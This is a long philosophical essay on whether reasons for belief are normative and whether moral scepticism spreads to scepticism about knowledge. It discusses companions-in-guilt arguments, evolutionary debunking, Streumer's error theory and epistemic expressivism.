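Suppose you glance at a doorstep and see eleven pebbles on it. You don't care how many there are, and it will never matter to you or anyone else. What you see certainly counts in favour of its being *true* that there are eleven. Cowie doubts that it also counts in favour of *believing* this, and thinks that anyone who says it does has to explain why. He compares evidence with the law. An unjust law can give someone a legal reason to do something terrible without giving them any real reason to do it. Similarly, evidence might give us real reasons to believe something only when we have some further reason to want the truth.

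Glüer and Wikforss reach a similar conclusion by considering the nature of evidence. If evidence is a matter of which propositions imply others or make them more probable, it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, and they see little temptation to call it normative. We can derive advice from it, as Gottlob Frege derived rules for pursuing the truth from the laws of logic, which he thought were not themselves about how anyone should think. But such advice is only instrumental, meant for people who have certain goals.

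Thomas Kelly argues that this account of evidence can't be right. Suppose a father sees small white spots inside his daughter's cheeks. Such spots make measles very likely, but he has never heard of the connection. Kelly would say that the father has no reason to believe she has measles, so the evidence that gives people reasons can't just be an objective relation between propositions. Kelly concludes that evidence is normative. Glüer and Wikforss reply that the father might have a reason without knowing it. And even if evidence depends on what else a person believes, it doesn't follow that evidence is normative, unless we assume that reasons for belief are normative, which is what Kelly needs to show.

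Even someone who believes in epistemic duties can accept that facts about evidence don't depend on those duties. Matthias Steup's rule is that people ought to believe something if and only if they have sufficient evidence for it. The rule adds a duty to existing facts about what is evidence for what. Without that duty, spots would still be evidence of measles.

Joyce (2019), in *Moral and epistemic normativity*, also thinks that moral and epistemic normativity differ significantly. He holds that companions in guilt arguments overlook what error theorists find so troubling about moral properties, which he earlier called the practical "oomph" of morality. He thinks someone can therefore doubt moral normativity without doubting epistemic normativity. The pebble example supports his view, because it is hard to feel any demand to form a belief about the pebbles. A letter about a father's cancer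 is a better example for his opponents, although some of its apparent authority may come from how much a father's health usually matters.

Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, argues that we can't separate evidence from reasons in this way. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", even though it can easily rain without my believing it. Campbell thinks that "I have evidence that p, but I have no reason to believe it" is absurd too. A hiker called Abe might find a paw print and call it evidence that a tiger is nearby, but add that it is no reason to believe there is one, because tigers don't interest him. Campbell considers Abe's claim worse than Moore's sentence, because it is doubtful that Abe's claim could be true.

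Campbell would say that it is up to you whether to count the pebbles, but that once you have evidence about their number, you have a reason to believe what it supports. Similarly, it may be up to you whether to make a promise, but not whether it binds you once you have made it. If having a reason to believe something depended on being interested in it, a child with no interest in mathematics would have no reason to believe that two plus two is four.

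Sharon Street has suggested that responding to evidence is just part of what we mean by "believing", as the ban on castling through check is part of chess. Campbell replies that people who dropped the castling rule would still be playing a game, but a person who stopped treating anything as evidence would no longer have thoughts about the world. What we count as evidence partly settles what our beliefs are about. Suppose explorers near Alpha Centauri find animals that eat only plants and are genetically similar to tigers but share no ancestry with them. Whether these animals refute Abe's belief that all tigers are carnivorous depends on whether ancestry counts as evidence of being a tiger. If Abe had no commitments about such matters, it would be unclear what the belief was about.

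This argument requires a controversial theory of thought, on which what a belief is about always depends partly on what the believer is willing to count as evidence. Campbell admits that more needs to be said about animals, which seem to have beliefs but can't reflect on the evidence for them. Even if the theory is true, it shows only that we can't have beliefs without responding to evidence. Cowie doubts that it would matter if we couldn't opt out of believing, since a practice doesn't gain authority just because nobody can opt out of it.

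Campbell and Heathwood start from nearly the same odd sentence, but Heathwood concludes that reasons for belief are only facts about probability, while Campbell concludes that evidence already has authority. Campbell argues that evidence therefore can't reduce to probabilities, which relate one state of affairs to another and don't involve a believer. He quotes Heathwood's concession that a successful reduction would suggest that, in some sense, "epistemic normativity is not real normativity".

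The sentence is odd partly because "reason to believe" often just means "evidence". On that reading it is contradictory, but we can't conclude anything about authority from that. To test for authority, we need a sentence that mentions it, such as "I can see that there are eleven pebbles, but nothing requires or even favours my having an opinion about it, given that nobody cares." This may be false, but it doesn't sound absurd.

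## Doubting our knowledge of normative facts instead of their existence

Premise 4 of the collapse argument is that there are no categorical, robustly normative reasons. A more cautious normative sceptic claims only that nobody can know whether there are any. On this view, a bystander may have a reason to save a drowning child, and dinosaur bones may be a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, but we have no way of finding out. If knowledge requires such reasons, it may seem to follow that we can't know anything else either.

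### A child who sees a cat

Three-year-old Nina looks out of the window and sees a cat on the wall. If Premises 1 to 3 are true, she knows that there is a cat only if there is a robustly normative reason to believe it. The cautious sceptic says that nobody knows whether there is such a reason. To conclude that Nina doesn't know there is a cat, we would have to add that there is no such reason, which the cautious sceptic does not claim. If there is one, Nina can know that there is a cat even though nobody, including her, knows that the reason exists.

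Alston warns against this kind of inference in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*. Being justified in believing something is different from being justified in believing that one is justified, and the second may require much more. Alston's dog knows that they are going for a walk because it sees him getting out its chain, though it has no concept of evidence. People can learn the local news from a reliable newspaper even if they have only assumed that it is reliable.

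Alston finds the same confusion in a familiar sceptical argument. A man looking out of his window claims to know that a car is parked outside. If an omnipotent spirit were producing his visual experience, he would not know by sight that the car is there. He doesn't know that no spirit is doing so, and the sceptic concludes that he doesn't know about the car. But the first premise makes his knowledge depend on what causes his experience, not on what he knows about the cause. Likewise, food made of cardboard would not nourish you, but real food nourishes you even if you don't know that it isn't cardboard. Alston thinks the argument shows at most that the man doesn't know *that he knows*, and even this requires the controversial assumption that to know something, you have to know that each of its necessary conditions holds.

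The cautious normative sceptic assumes only that nobody can know normative facts, but can reach a similar conclusion. Suppose Nina's father knows Premises 1 to 3 and knows that Nina knows there is a cat. He could then deduce that there is a robustly normative reason to believe that there is a cat. He would then know a normative fact, which the sceptic says is impossible. So if the sceptic is right, nobody who knows the premises knows that anyone knows anything.

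This is strange, but it is not radical scepticism. Navarro (2026), in *The Ethics of Scepticism*, distinguishes the ancient Academic sceptics, who denied that we have knowledge, from the Pyrrhonian sceptics, who suspended judgement about whether we have it. The cautious normative sceptic is in the Pyrrhonians' position, since Nina may know a great deal but the sceptic can't tell whether she does.

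*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that separating the levels in this way avoids the sceptic's challenge only by turning rationalists into fideists, who ultimately rely on faith (here, faith in reason). This may fairly describe Nina's father if he says that he probably knows things but can't show that he does. But the objection concerns how well he can defend his knowledge, and Nina can know about the cat without defending anything.

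### Knowing that one knows

The cautious sceptic could try to close the gap with the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. The argument would then be:

1. If Nina knows that there is a cat, she knows that she knows it.
2. If she knows that she knows it, someone in her position could use Premises 1 to 3 to work out that there is a robustly normative reason to believe it, and so come to know a normative fact.
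3. Nobody can come to know a normative fact.
4. So Nina doesn't know that there is a cat.

For this to yield radical scepticism, the principle has to hold for all or nearly all knowledge. Alston says that few philosophers accept anything so strong, and Nina seems to be a counterexample, because she may not yet have the concept of knowledge. Roderick Chisholm defended a weaker version, on which people know that they know something if they know it *and consider whether they know it*. Nina has never considered whether she knows about the cat, so the weaker version doesn't threaten her knowledge. Combined with cautious scepticism, it has the peculiar result that her father also knows about the cat until he wonders whether he does.

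Timothy Williamson's objection, which Srinivasan (2013) explains and defends in *The Fragile Estate*, applies to reflective adults as well. A woman feels freezing at dawn and hot at noon, and warms up very slowly in between. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it, and that if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next. She feels cold at dawn, so she knows it, so she still feels cold a moment later, and so on. It follows that she feels cold at noon, which is false. Williamson concludes that she doesn't always know that she feels cold when she does.

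The second supposition needs defending, and most critics attack it. Srinivasan defends it by pointing out that our beliefs are not very fine-grained. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, she is in almost the same state as a moment later, when she no longer feels cold but is still disposed to believe that she does. So even if her belief is true at that last moment, it is too unreliable to be knowledge.

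The same reasoning applies to knowledge. Suppose the cat walks away into thick fog while Nina's father watches. At some point he can only just see well enough to know it is a cat. A step later he no longer knows, but he would still be inclined to think he does. So at the earlier point he knows it is a cat without knowing that he knows.

This refutes the principle only for borderline cases. A sceptic could reply that when people know something *clearly*, they can know that they know it, and that this is enough to threaten most of our knowledge. But this weaker claim needs its own defence, which a normative sceptic would struggle to provide. If knowledge requires a normative fact, and nobody can know such facts, we should expect people to know many things without knowing that they know them. Plausibly, we can usually tell when we know something only if we can usually tell whether the conditions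 for knowledge hold, and the sceptic denies that we can.

### When doubt undermines a belief

Suppose you add up a restaurant bill and then learn that a drug you took earlier impairs mathematical reasoning. Even if your total is correct, you should now be less confident in it. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, calls this kind of information higher-order evidence, because it concerns your ability to judge the evidence rather than the bill itself. On a prominent view called calibrationism, your beliefs are unjustified if you have good reason to think that the way you formed them is unreliable. Even Alvin Goldman, who bases justification on reliability, adds a condition of this kind. Alston reports that Goldman allows that a belief can lose its justification simply because the person believes they are not permitted to hold it.

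A sceptic might propose more generally that doubting whether a belief is justified undermines the belief. To support radical scepticism, this principle would have to cover doubts about whether there are any reasons at all, as well as doubts about reliability. It would also have to apply to people who have never had such doubts, including Nina.

The main objection is that the drug makes your total more likely to be wrong, whereas doubting whether there are robustly normative reasons doesn't make Nina's father any more likely to be mistaken about the cat. He can be sure that he nearly always recognises cats correctly, and be unsure only whether this counts in favour of believing what he sees.

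One could reply that it is irrational to keep believing something while seriously doubting whether there is any reason to believe it. If irrationality destroys knowledge, philosophers may lose some of their knowledge while they are thinking about normative scepticism, but nearly everyone else would know as much as before. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, even the philosophers would keep their knowledge, since she thinks that people can know things that it is unreasonable of them to believe.

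### Evolution and beliefs about reasons

Even if doubting normative knowledge doesn't threaten other knowledge, the usual arguments for such doubts might. A moral sceptic who appeals to evolution or disagreement needs a principle about when these undermine a belief, and that principle may apply to beliefs about cats as well as to moral beliefs.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. For example, most people think they have stronger obligations to their own children than to strangers, and parents with this attitude tended to leave more descendants. If we had evolved as lions did, males might feel that certain situations called for killing another male's offspring.

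Realists about value think that some facts about value don't depend on our attitudes. Street asks how evolution could have led us to these facts. If evolution has no connection to them, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection won't correct our values, because we can test them only against other values that evolution has also influenced.

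The realist could say instead that our ancestors survived because they recognised the truth about value. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who feel obliged to look after their children usually do, which is enough to explain why they have more descendants, whether or not the obligation is real. Street concludes that facts about value depend on our attitudes. Someone who insists that these facts are independent of our attitudes could instead accept the cautious sceptic's view that they exist but we can't know them.

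The argument does not apply to Nina's belief about the cat. Street accepts that it helps creatures to notice fires and predators, because fires burn them and predators eat them. We have to mention predators to explain why it was useful to believe that one was coming, but we can explain why it was useful to care for one's children without mentioning any moral facts.

Beliefs about epistemic reasons are more vulnerable. In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), Street discusses the fact that all the tigers we have met so far were carnivorous. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a class handout on that paper, distinguishes the claim that this fact makes it more likely that the next tiger will be carnivorous from the claim that the fact is therefore a *reason to believe* this. People who expected the next tiger to eat them kept away from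 it, which helped them survive whether or not they had a robustly normative reason to expect this.

Street gives realists about epistemic reasons two options. They could say that treating evidence as a reason is part of what it is to have beliefs. But then, Street argues, no believer could be badly wrong about whether evidence provides reasons, so whether it does depends on our attitudes after all. If they reject the first option, they face the original problem of explaining how evolution led us to the right view about reasons.

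The handout objects to Street's argument against the first option. If Ben decides whether there is intelligent life on the moon only by asking what would be amusing, perhaps he has no real belief about it. But he could still weigh evidence on the philosophical question of whether evidence provides reasons, and reach the wrong answer. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) argues that neither option is very dangerous for realists.

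Even if Street's argument shows that realists can't know what gives us reason to believe what, they would still know about tigers, for the same reason that Nina knows about the cat. It is no accident that people who respond to evidence are right about tigers, even if it is luck that they believe what there is reason to believe. Similarly, a driver who slows to 30 miles an hour because the road is bumpy may obey the speed limit by luck, but it isn't luck that she avoids the potholes. The objection that knowledge can't depend on luck therefore succeeds only if knowledge requires people to respond to reasons *because* they are reasons, and Nina does not seem to do that.

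Mathematics is a harder case. Justin Clarke-Doane argued in 2012 that the evolutionary challenge to moral realism is equally a challenge to mathematical realism. Suppose our ancestors saw two lions go behind a rock and only one come out. Believing that two minus one is one helped them, because a lion was still there. But we can describe the danger without mentioning numbers: a lion went behind the rock, a different lion did too, and one of them has not come out. If mathematical truths are about abstract numbers, the lions alone seem to explain why the belief was useful. Someone who thinks this kind of explanation undermines moral knowledge may therefore have to give up knowledge of arithmetic too.

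### How much a debunker sets aside

Whether debunking spreads further depends on the principle behind it. Street compares evolution to a careless hypnotist. If you learned that hypnosis had given you your belief about who was the twentieth US president, you would need some other reason to keep it. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, finds here the general principle that you can't rationally keep a belief if you have no good reason to think it is true. That reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question. Otherwise a realist could say that evolution made us think pain is bad and, luckily, it is bad.

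Vavova replies that we have no independent reason to trust perception either. We can test our eyes with our ears, but we can't test all our senses without relying on at least one of them. If we set aside everything we have learned through perception, we also lose the evidence for evolution. As Vavova puts it, "We have set aside too much." The principle leads to general scepticism even without any claims about natural selection.

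Koon defends a more modest principle, that beliefs lose their justification if the independent evidence suggests, on balance, that they are *unreliable*. This doesn't threaten perception, because a lack of independent evidence that our senses are reliable is not evidence that they are unreliable. According to Koon, Vavova also objects that we can't show that our moral beliefs are unreliable without assuming something about what morality is like. Koon answers that we sometimes can. If you learned that someone had chosen one of your beliefs by spinning a roulette wheel, you would have reason to distrust it whatever it was about. Moral beliefs may not be that random, but the example shows that we can have evidence against a source of beliefs without knowing which of them are false.

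This principle is itself a claim about justification, so if evolution undermines our beliefs about epistemic reasons, it may undermine our belief in the principle. Koon gives three replies:

- There is little empirical support for the claim that evolution undermines epistemic principles as it does moral ones.
- The objection would imply that moral beliefs could survive any evidence that our whole capacity for normative reasoning was impaired, because that evidence would also count against our epistemic principles.
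- The debunker contradicts herself only if she is also a realist about epistemic principles.

The second reply seems right. Damage to one's judgement about evidence can't protect one's moral beliefs. The third reply would help a moral sceptic who rejects Premise 3, but not one who thinks epistemic reasons have attitude-independent authority. Such a sceptic could still say that the principle may be true, and may undermine moral beliefs, even though nobody knows that it is true. That position is consistent, but it is a weak argument for moral scepticism.

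Someone might also try to debunk our belief that people know things by arguing that our ancestors came to believe this only because it helped them cooperate. Cosker-Rowland's first answer is that the beliefs our ancestors called knowledge came from reliable processes and so presumably were knowledge. But if knowledge also requires a robustly normative reason, this shows only that our ancestors found reliable informants.

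Cosker-Rowland also replies that this kind of debunking would undermine almost everything. Believing in tables would have helped our ancestors even if there were only atoms arranged in the shape of tables. So if a belief is unjustified whenever it would have been useful even if false, we aren't justified in believing in tables, grass or people. This is a convincing reason to reject that standard for debunking a belief, but Street's argument doesn't need a standard that is so easy to meet. Whether or not the atoms make up a further object called a table, something solid was there, and people who failed to notice it bumped into it.

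### Disagreement about epistemic principles

Moral sceptics also argue that nobody knows the answers to moral questions because well-informed people persistently disagree about them. But epistemologists also disagree about epistemic principles. For example, they dispute whether reliability is enough for justification and, as Koon notes, whether we may use only independent evidence when judging our own reliability. If persistent disagreement rules out knowledge, nobody knows which of these principles are correct. Philosophers also dispute the significance of disagreement, so nobody would know that it rules out knowledge.

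Srinivasan makes a similar point about sceptics who argue from the origins of our beliefs. They often present their arguments as plain science, but they rely on principles about evidence and justification that not all epistemologists accept. If variation in people's judgements is a reason for doubt, it is also a reason to doubt those principles. Srinivasan suggests that philosophers could instead accept that knowledge depends partly on luck, including the luck of having acquired one's beliefs in a good way.

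The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus made disagreement about such principles look far more threatening by arguing that we can't settle a dispute about the criterion of truth without an accepted criterion, and can't have an accepted criterion until we settle the dispute. Alston considers a version of this argument about justification. A belief is justified only if it satisfies a valid epistemic principle. So it may seem that Nina must first be justified in thinking that some valid principle applies to her belief, which requires a further principle, and so on without end.

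Alston replies that the regress never starts. Nina's belief has to satisfy a valid principle, but she doesn't have to know that it does. An internalist and a reliabilist standing beside her at the window would disagree about why her belief is justified, but they would agree that there is a cat on the wall. Even if their dispute prevents them from knowing which epistemic principle is correct, all three can still know that the cat is there.

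A principle about disagreement would still apply beyond morality, to those parts of history, economics and religion where informed people persistently disagree, but it would not rule out knowledge that hardly anyone disputes. Similarly, we have evidence of unreliability for only some ways of forming beliefs. The principles that lead to radical scepticism set conditions that even Nina's belief can't meet, such as having an independent reason to trust her senses or knowing that she knows. A moral sceptic who relies on one of those principles must also deny that Nina knows about the cat. A moral sceptic who relies on a more selective principle can accept that she knows, but may have trouble claiming to know that the principle is correct.

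## Denying normative facts everywhere: error theory and expressivism

Some philosophers accept Premise 4 for belief as well as for action. General error theorists think that claims about reasons are attempts to describe normative facts, which always fail because there are none. Expressivists agree that there are no normative facts, but think that we use claims about reasons, justification and perhaps knowledge for something other than describing the world. An error theorist who also accepts Premises 1 and 2 has to say that nobody knows anything, while an expressivist hopes to keep saying that people know a great deal.

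### Streumer's case for a general error theory

According to Streumer, every normative judgement ascribes a property that nothing has, so every such judgement is false. This applies to judgements about the means to our ends as well as those about morality and belief. On this view, Foot's traveller has no reason to take the train home even if he wants to go home, and the hospital letter gives Ella no reason to believe that her father has cancer.

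Robert Koons, reviewing Streumer's book, explains that the case for the theory has three steps. The first is that normative judgements can be true or false, which rules out expressivism. The second is that the properties these judgements ascribe do not reduce to natural ones, and the third is that those properties are not of some further, irreducible kind either. If all three steps are correct, there are no normative properties.

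The main argument for the third step starts from the idea that if one act is right and another is not, they must also differ in some non-normative way. If we described every possible right act in entirely non-normative terms and joined the descriptions with "or", the resulting description, though very long, would fit all right acts and no others, in every possible situation. Streumer also holds that if two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property. So if there were a property of rightness, it would be the non-normative property that this description picks out.

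Koons rejects the principle that properties are identical if they necessarily belong to the same things. Necessarily, a closed figure is a triangle if and only if its interior angles add up to 180 degrees. But being a triangle explains why the angles add up to 180 degrees, and nothing explains itself, so these seem to be two properties. Similarly, a moral law might help to explain why an act is right without helping to explain why the act fits the long description.

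This argument doesn't rely on claims about desires, motivation or the strangeness of demands that hold regardless of what we want, and it applies to being a reason for belief just as it applies to being right. Pointing out that reasons for belief have less "oomph" than moral reasons therefore doesn't answer Streumer. An opponent has to find a mistake in the argument or show that reasons for belief reduce to natural facts.

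### Three charges of self-defeat

Critics often call a general error theory self-defeating. They may mean any of three things:

- The theory implies its own falsity.
- The theory leaves no reason to believe it.
- Nobody could believe the theory.

*Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons* (Chevarie-Cossette 2018) reserves the term "self-refuting" for cases of the first kind. An example is "no universal proposition is true", which is itself a universal proposition and so cannot be true. The error theory isn't self-refuting in this way, because it implies the falsity only of judgements that ascribe normative properties to things. The theory itself is a claim about which properties exist and does not ascribe normative properties to anything.

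The second charge does not establish the first. If the error theory is true, there is no reason to believe it. This would show that the theory is false only if there were a reason to believe every truth, and some truths lack one. For example, the number of grains of sand on a certain beach at noon today was either odd or even, but nobody has any reason to believe that it was odd or that it was even.

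Koons has a different worry, about the argument for the theory. Streumer counts a predicate as normative if applying it to something conceptually entails that the thing is good, bad, right, wrong or a reason. Koons thinks we can explain conceptual entailment only by saying that anyone who understands both concepts has compelling *reason* to infer one from the other. If so, the argument for the error theory relies on a notion that the theory says applies to nothing. That would be a serious problem for the argument, though the theory could still be true. (Streumer could also try to explain conceptual entailment through the meanings of words, without mentioning reasons.)

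Even the second charge needs more support than it may seem to. Chevarie-Cossette reports Streumer's point that there is no reason to believe the theory *if it is true*. If it is false, there might be good but misleading reasons to believe it, just as there were good reasons to expect the Soviet ice hockey team to beat the Americans at the 1980 Olympics. Streumer does accept that there is no reason to believe the error theory, but on the different ground that we are unable to believe it and cannot have a reason to believe what we are unable to believe.

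### Whether anyone could believe the theory

Streumer's argument for this rests on four conditions, which Zhou and Borchert discuss in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*. A person believes something only if they:

- are very confident of it,
- understand it adequately,
- believe whatever they believe it to entail, and
- do not believe that there is no reason to believe it.

Suppose that Priya tries to believe the error theory. If she understands it adequately, she knows it entails that there is no reason to believe it. By the third condition, she must then believe that there is no reason to believe the theory. But by the fourth condition, this prevents her from believing the theory.

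Streumer supports the fourth condition with an example in *Are there true philosophical theories that we cannot believe?*, a blog post published by Oxford University Press. He says that if we explicitly thought there was no reason whatsoever to believe that Socrates was a philosopher, our belief that he was one would disappear. He reports that he cannot believe the error theory himself. Each argument for it convinces him when he considers it alone, but he cannot believe the theory when he considers them together.

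Streumer doesn't think our inability to believe the error theory counts against it, because a theory can be true even if nobody can believe it. He also denies that he is insincere in defending it, since he asserts only that the arguments against the alternatives together *seem to show* that it is true. Koons replies that this leaves the book's purpose unclear. Streumer says he wants to get as close as possible to the truth, but since he can't believe the error theory, he can't believe that approaching it brings anyone closer to the truth. Koons suggests reading him as a Pyrrhonian sceptic, whose arguments lead us to suspend judgement.

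Zhou and Borchert offer counterexamples to each of the four conditions. In one, Smith believes that there are 354 jelly beans in a jar, though he can't be very confident of such an exact number. In another, many people believe that electrons can be entangled but don't really understand quantum entanglement.

Their counterexample to the third condition comes from the sorites paradox. Someone believes that a man of 100 is old and that a child of two is not. She realises this entails that a billionth of a second can make the difference between being old and not being old, since otherwise nobody could become old by ageing a billionth of a second at a time. Yet she believes that a billionth of a second can't make that difference. She knows her beliefs are incoherent, but it seems possible to have them. Streumer discusses authors who believe everything in their books but also believe that they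 have made a mistake somewhere, and he answers that the problem arises only from combining several beliefs. He can't give that answer here, because the two claims about age can form a single belief.

The fourth condition matters most. Zhou and Borchert imagine an epistemology student whose professor convinces him that there is no reason to believe anything, by arguing that every chain of reasons goes on forever, runs in a circle or stops somewhere arbitrary. The student would surely still believe many things, such as that he is sitting in a classroom. In *On Believing the Error Theory*, Hyun and Sampson (2014) make a similar point, drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A person might think that nothing justifies her belief that her senses are reliable, but still hold it because she is by nature unable to give it up.

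Streumer makes an exception for compulsive beliefs, and these examples may fall under it. The student can't help believing that he is in a classroom, but nobody is compelled to believe a theory in metaethics. One reader of Streumer's post suggested religious belief as a counterexample, since some people say they have no evidence for heaven and are proud to believe in it anyway. But these people presumably think that something other than evidence counts in favour of believing, and the error theory implies that nothing does.

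Hyun and Sampson also argue more directly that people could believe the theory. They imagine a world where everyone is an error theorist. Schools teach the theory to young children, and on Sundays people gather to hear readings from Mackie and sing hymns about him. Nobody has ever heard of another view. It seems likely that at least some of these people would be fully confident in the theory.

Streumer could say that those people don't understand what they are singing about, because they haven't noticed what it implies about reasons for belief. Hyun and Sampson reject the idea that understanding a claim requires noticing its obvious consequences. Someone can believe that there are no animals in the room without having thought about whether there are any falcons. This is a good reply, but it applies only to believers who haven't thought about the consequence. If a child in the congregation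 asked what reason there is to believe the hymns, some of the adults might lose their confidence, while others might carry on as before, like the sceptical student. How they would react seems to be a question for psychology, but Streumer's argument was supposed to settle it in advance.

### Whether unbelievability protects the theory

Streumer claims that our inability to believe the theory helps to answer objections to it, and so makes it more likely to be true. One common objection is that the theory implies that torturing children for fun isn't wrong, and we are much more confident that it is wrong than that the theory is true. Streumer replies that our inability to believe the theory explains this difference in confidence, so the difference isn't evidence that the theory is false.

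Zhou and Borchert object that this reply depends on what Streumer means by "believe". He concedes that his conditions for belief are partly stipulative and that the word has other correct uses. But his critics use the word in its ordinary sense. If they can believe the theory in that sense and still find it incredible, saying that they couldn't believe it in his sense doesn't answer their objection.

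Other critics accept for the sake of argument that nobody can believe the theory. Koons points out that a possible explanation of our confidence may not be the actual one. Perhaps we are confident that torture is wrong because it *is* wrong, and Streumer would need evidence that this isn't the explanation. Hyun and Sampson add that a claim can seem true to people who don't believe it. For example, it may still seem to a moral error theorist that torture is wrong. So our being unable to believe the error theory doesn't fully explain why it doesn't even seem true to us.

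*Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* restates the objection so that nobody has to consider believing the theory. In the new version, we can believe every premise, and the conclusion is that the arguments for the theory can't all be sound. This is probably the hardest version to answer, since nobody doubts that we can believe a philosophical argument contains a mistake.

Streumer also has to explain why his theory isn't "toothless", Cuneo's term for a view that we can reject without making a rational mistake. He says that we can have reasons to come *close* to believing the theory, for instance by believing different parts of it at different times. But he also says that it can't undermine our moral convictions, because we can't believe it. Hyun and Sampson argue that these two claims conflict. Moral error theory is part of Streumer's theory, and if we have reasons to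 believe that part, this threatens our moral convictions. If we have no reasons to come close to believing the theory, it is toothless.

In the comments below his post, Streumer in effect answers this. He expects that coming close to believing the theory would slightly reduce our confidence in all our normative judgements in the same way, and so would not change which ones we make. That is plausible for someone who merely thinks there are impressive arguments for the theory, but less so for someone who fully believes the moral part, even briefly.

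Chevarie-Cossette agrees with Streumer that we lack reasons to believe the theory, but explains this differently and concludes that there is no point in coming close to believing it. We *know* that if the theory is true, there is no reason to believe it. So we know that any reason to believe it would exist only if it were false, and would therefore be misleading. Chevarie-Cossette compares such a reason to an informant who we know either works for the enemy or has no information. Relying on what he tells us would be unreasonable either way.

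If psychology were the only obstacle to believing the error theory, coming close to believing it might make sense. A pathologically suspicious woman may be unable to believe what her kind neighbour tells her, and so, on Streumer's view, have no reason to believe it. But she could still have good reason to become a little less doubtful. The obstacle to believing the error theory, however, would remain even if our psychology changed.

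One might object that a misleading reason is still a reason. Suppose Mike sees a newspaper headline about flooding in Hackney, then learns from a more reliable source that the weather there is sunny. Perhaps the headline is still a reason to believe that it is raining, but the better report outweighs it. Chevarie-Cossette is willing to say only that we have *insufficient* reason to believe the error theory. But Mike's headline could become a sufficient reason again if the better report turned out to be unreliable, whereas reasons for the error theory could never become sufficient as long as we knew what the theory implied.

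If this is right, nobody who believes in reasons should accept the theory, however good the arguments for it seem. But this isn't a problem for error theorists, who already deny that there is sufficient reason to believe anything. And it doesn't show that the theory is false, for the same reason that the second charge doesn't establish the first.

### What the theory implies about knowledge

Streumer denies that there are categorical or hypothetical reasons for belief, so Premises 1 and 2 turn his theory into radical scepticism even without Premise 3. He can't avoid this by saying that Maya's reason to believe her thermometer depends on her wanting to save her tomatoes. If his theory and both premises are true, she doesn't know how cold it is.

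According to Chevarie-Cossette, however, Streumer accepts that there is knowledge. To do so consistently, he has to reject Premise 1 or Premise 2. He can't do this if part of what "knows" means is that the knower has a reason to believe what they know. "Knows" would then be a normative word on something like his own definition, and on his theory the claim that Maya knows the temperature would be false, like the claim that lying is wrong. But he can if knowledge consists only of natural facts, as Sylvan thinks.

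In either case, nobody could know the error theory itself, if Streumer is right that nobody can believe it, because knowledge requires belief.

Streumer's conditions on belief also affect the collapse argument, because premises 3 and 4 together entail that there are no epistemic reasons. If Streumer is right, someone who sees this can't believe both premises, so the argument could never persuade them that nobody knows anything. If Chevarie-Cossette is right, nobody who sees this could have sufficient reason to believe both premises. Cuneo and Cosker-Rowland would welcome either result. But an argument that can't persuade anyone may still be sound, so neither result shows which premise is false.

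### Knowledge claims as approval

In ethics, expressivists say that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan not to steal, rather than describing stealing. Michael Ridge thinks the arguments for this view "carry over nicely" to talk of knowledge and justification. According to Matthew Chrisman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemic versions of expressivism all treat epistemic judgements as at least partly like desires in their "direction of fit". We should change a belief when it doesn't match the world, but we try to change the world when it doesn't match a desire.

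Mark Heller holds that to say someone has knowledge is to say that their epistemic condition is good enough. Hartry Field wrote in 1996 that justification is a matter of policy, not fact, so that we can ask only whether a policy is good. His *Epistemology without metaphysics* develops this into a general theory of epistemic norms, influenced by Allan Gibbard's idea that norms of rationality are plans. On a view like this, someone who calls Maya's belief justified might be endorsing a policy of trusting thermometers that have usually been accurate.

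Field mostly discusses justification, but he is inclined to think that knowledge is evaluative too, and that accounts based only on reliability don't fully capture it. Chrisman's expressivism concerns how much justification a person needs to know something. Field goes further by applying his view to the standards of justification themselves. His worries about normative facts are much the same as Mackie's. An error theorist concludes from such worries that our epistemic judgements are false, while Field concludes that they are not straightforward statements of fact.

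Expressivists hope to avoid the collapse by explaining knowledge claims without appealing to normative facts. Suppose a friend says that Amy knows it is raining. On their account, the friend is, roughly, stating that it is raining and that Amy believes it, and expressing approval of relying on beliefs like hers. The two things stated are ordinary facts. The friend isn't also claiming that some normative fact holds, so the absence of normative facts doesn't make the remark false.

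The expressivist can accept Premises 1 and 2, since it would be odd to approve of relying on Amy's belief while rejecting every policy that supports it. The expressivist can also say that the hospital letter gives Ella a reason to believe her father is ill, whatever she wants. Saying this would express a policy of following such evidence, with no exception for people who would rather not know. Premises 3 and 4 are ambiguous on this view. If a "categorical reason" is a special kind of fact with authority over us, the expressivist accepts Premise 4 but rejects Premise 3. If calling something a categorical reason only expresses a policy like the one above, the expressivist can accept Premise 3 but has to reject Premise 4.

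Field might find this too neat. He doubts we can draw a sharp line between ordinary normative claims and philosophical claims about their status, and he expects that giving up realism about norms will make some difference to how we form and criticise beliefs. He is also reluctant to say that normative words don't stand for properties, because in an undemanding sense nearly every meaningful word of this sort does. He says instead that they don't stand for *straightforward* properties.

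The expressivist can say that Amy would still know that it is raining even if everyone stopped approving of people who trust their eyes. To say what Amy would know in that situation is to evaluate her belief, and we evaluate it by the policies we have now, not by the ones people would have then.

Conditionals are harder to explain, because someone who says "if Amy should believe that it is raining, she should take an umbrella" isn't endorsing any belief of Amy's. Field assesses evaluative sentences relative to a norm as well as a possible situation. A norm may require Amy to believe that it is raining, forbid her to believe it, or do neither, and "Amy should believe that it is raining" is true relative to the norms that require it. We can assess conditionals in the same way, and some, such as "if he is justified in believing it, he is justified in believing it", are true relative to every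 norm.

Field also denies that all policies are equally good. He thinks policies are better or worse relative to goals, though he is sceptical that there is a best one. If we want to know the temperature, reading a thermometer is a better policy than drawing numbers from a hat. Some policies may be incomparable, but that doesn't make them equally good. Policy A can be incomparable with both B and C even though C is clearly better than B. If incomparable policies were equally good, B and C would both be as good as A, so C could not be better than B.

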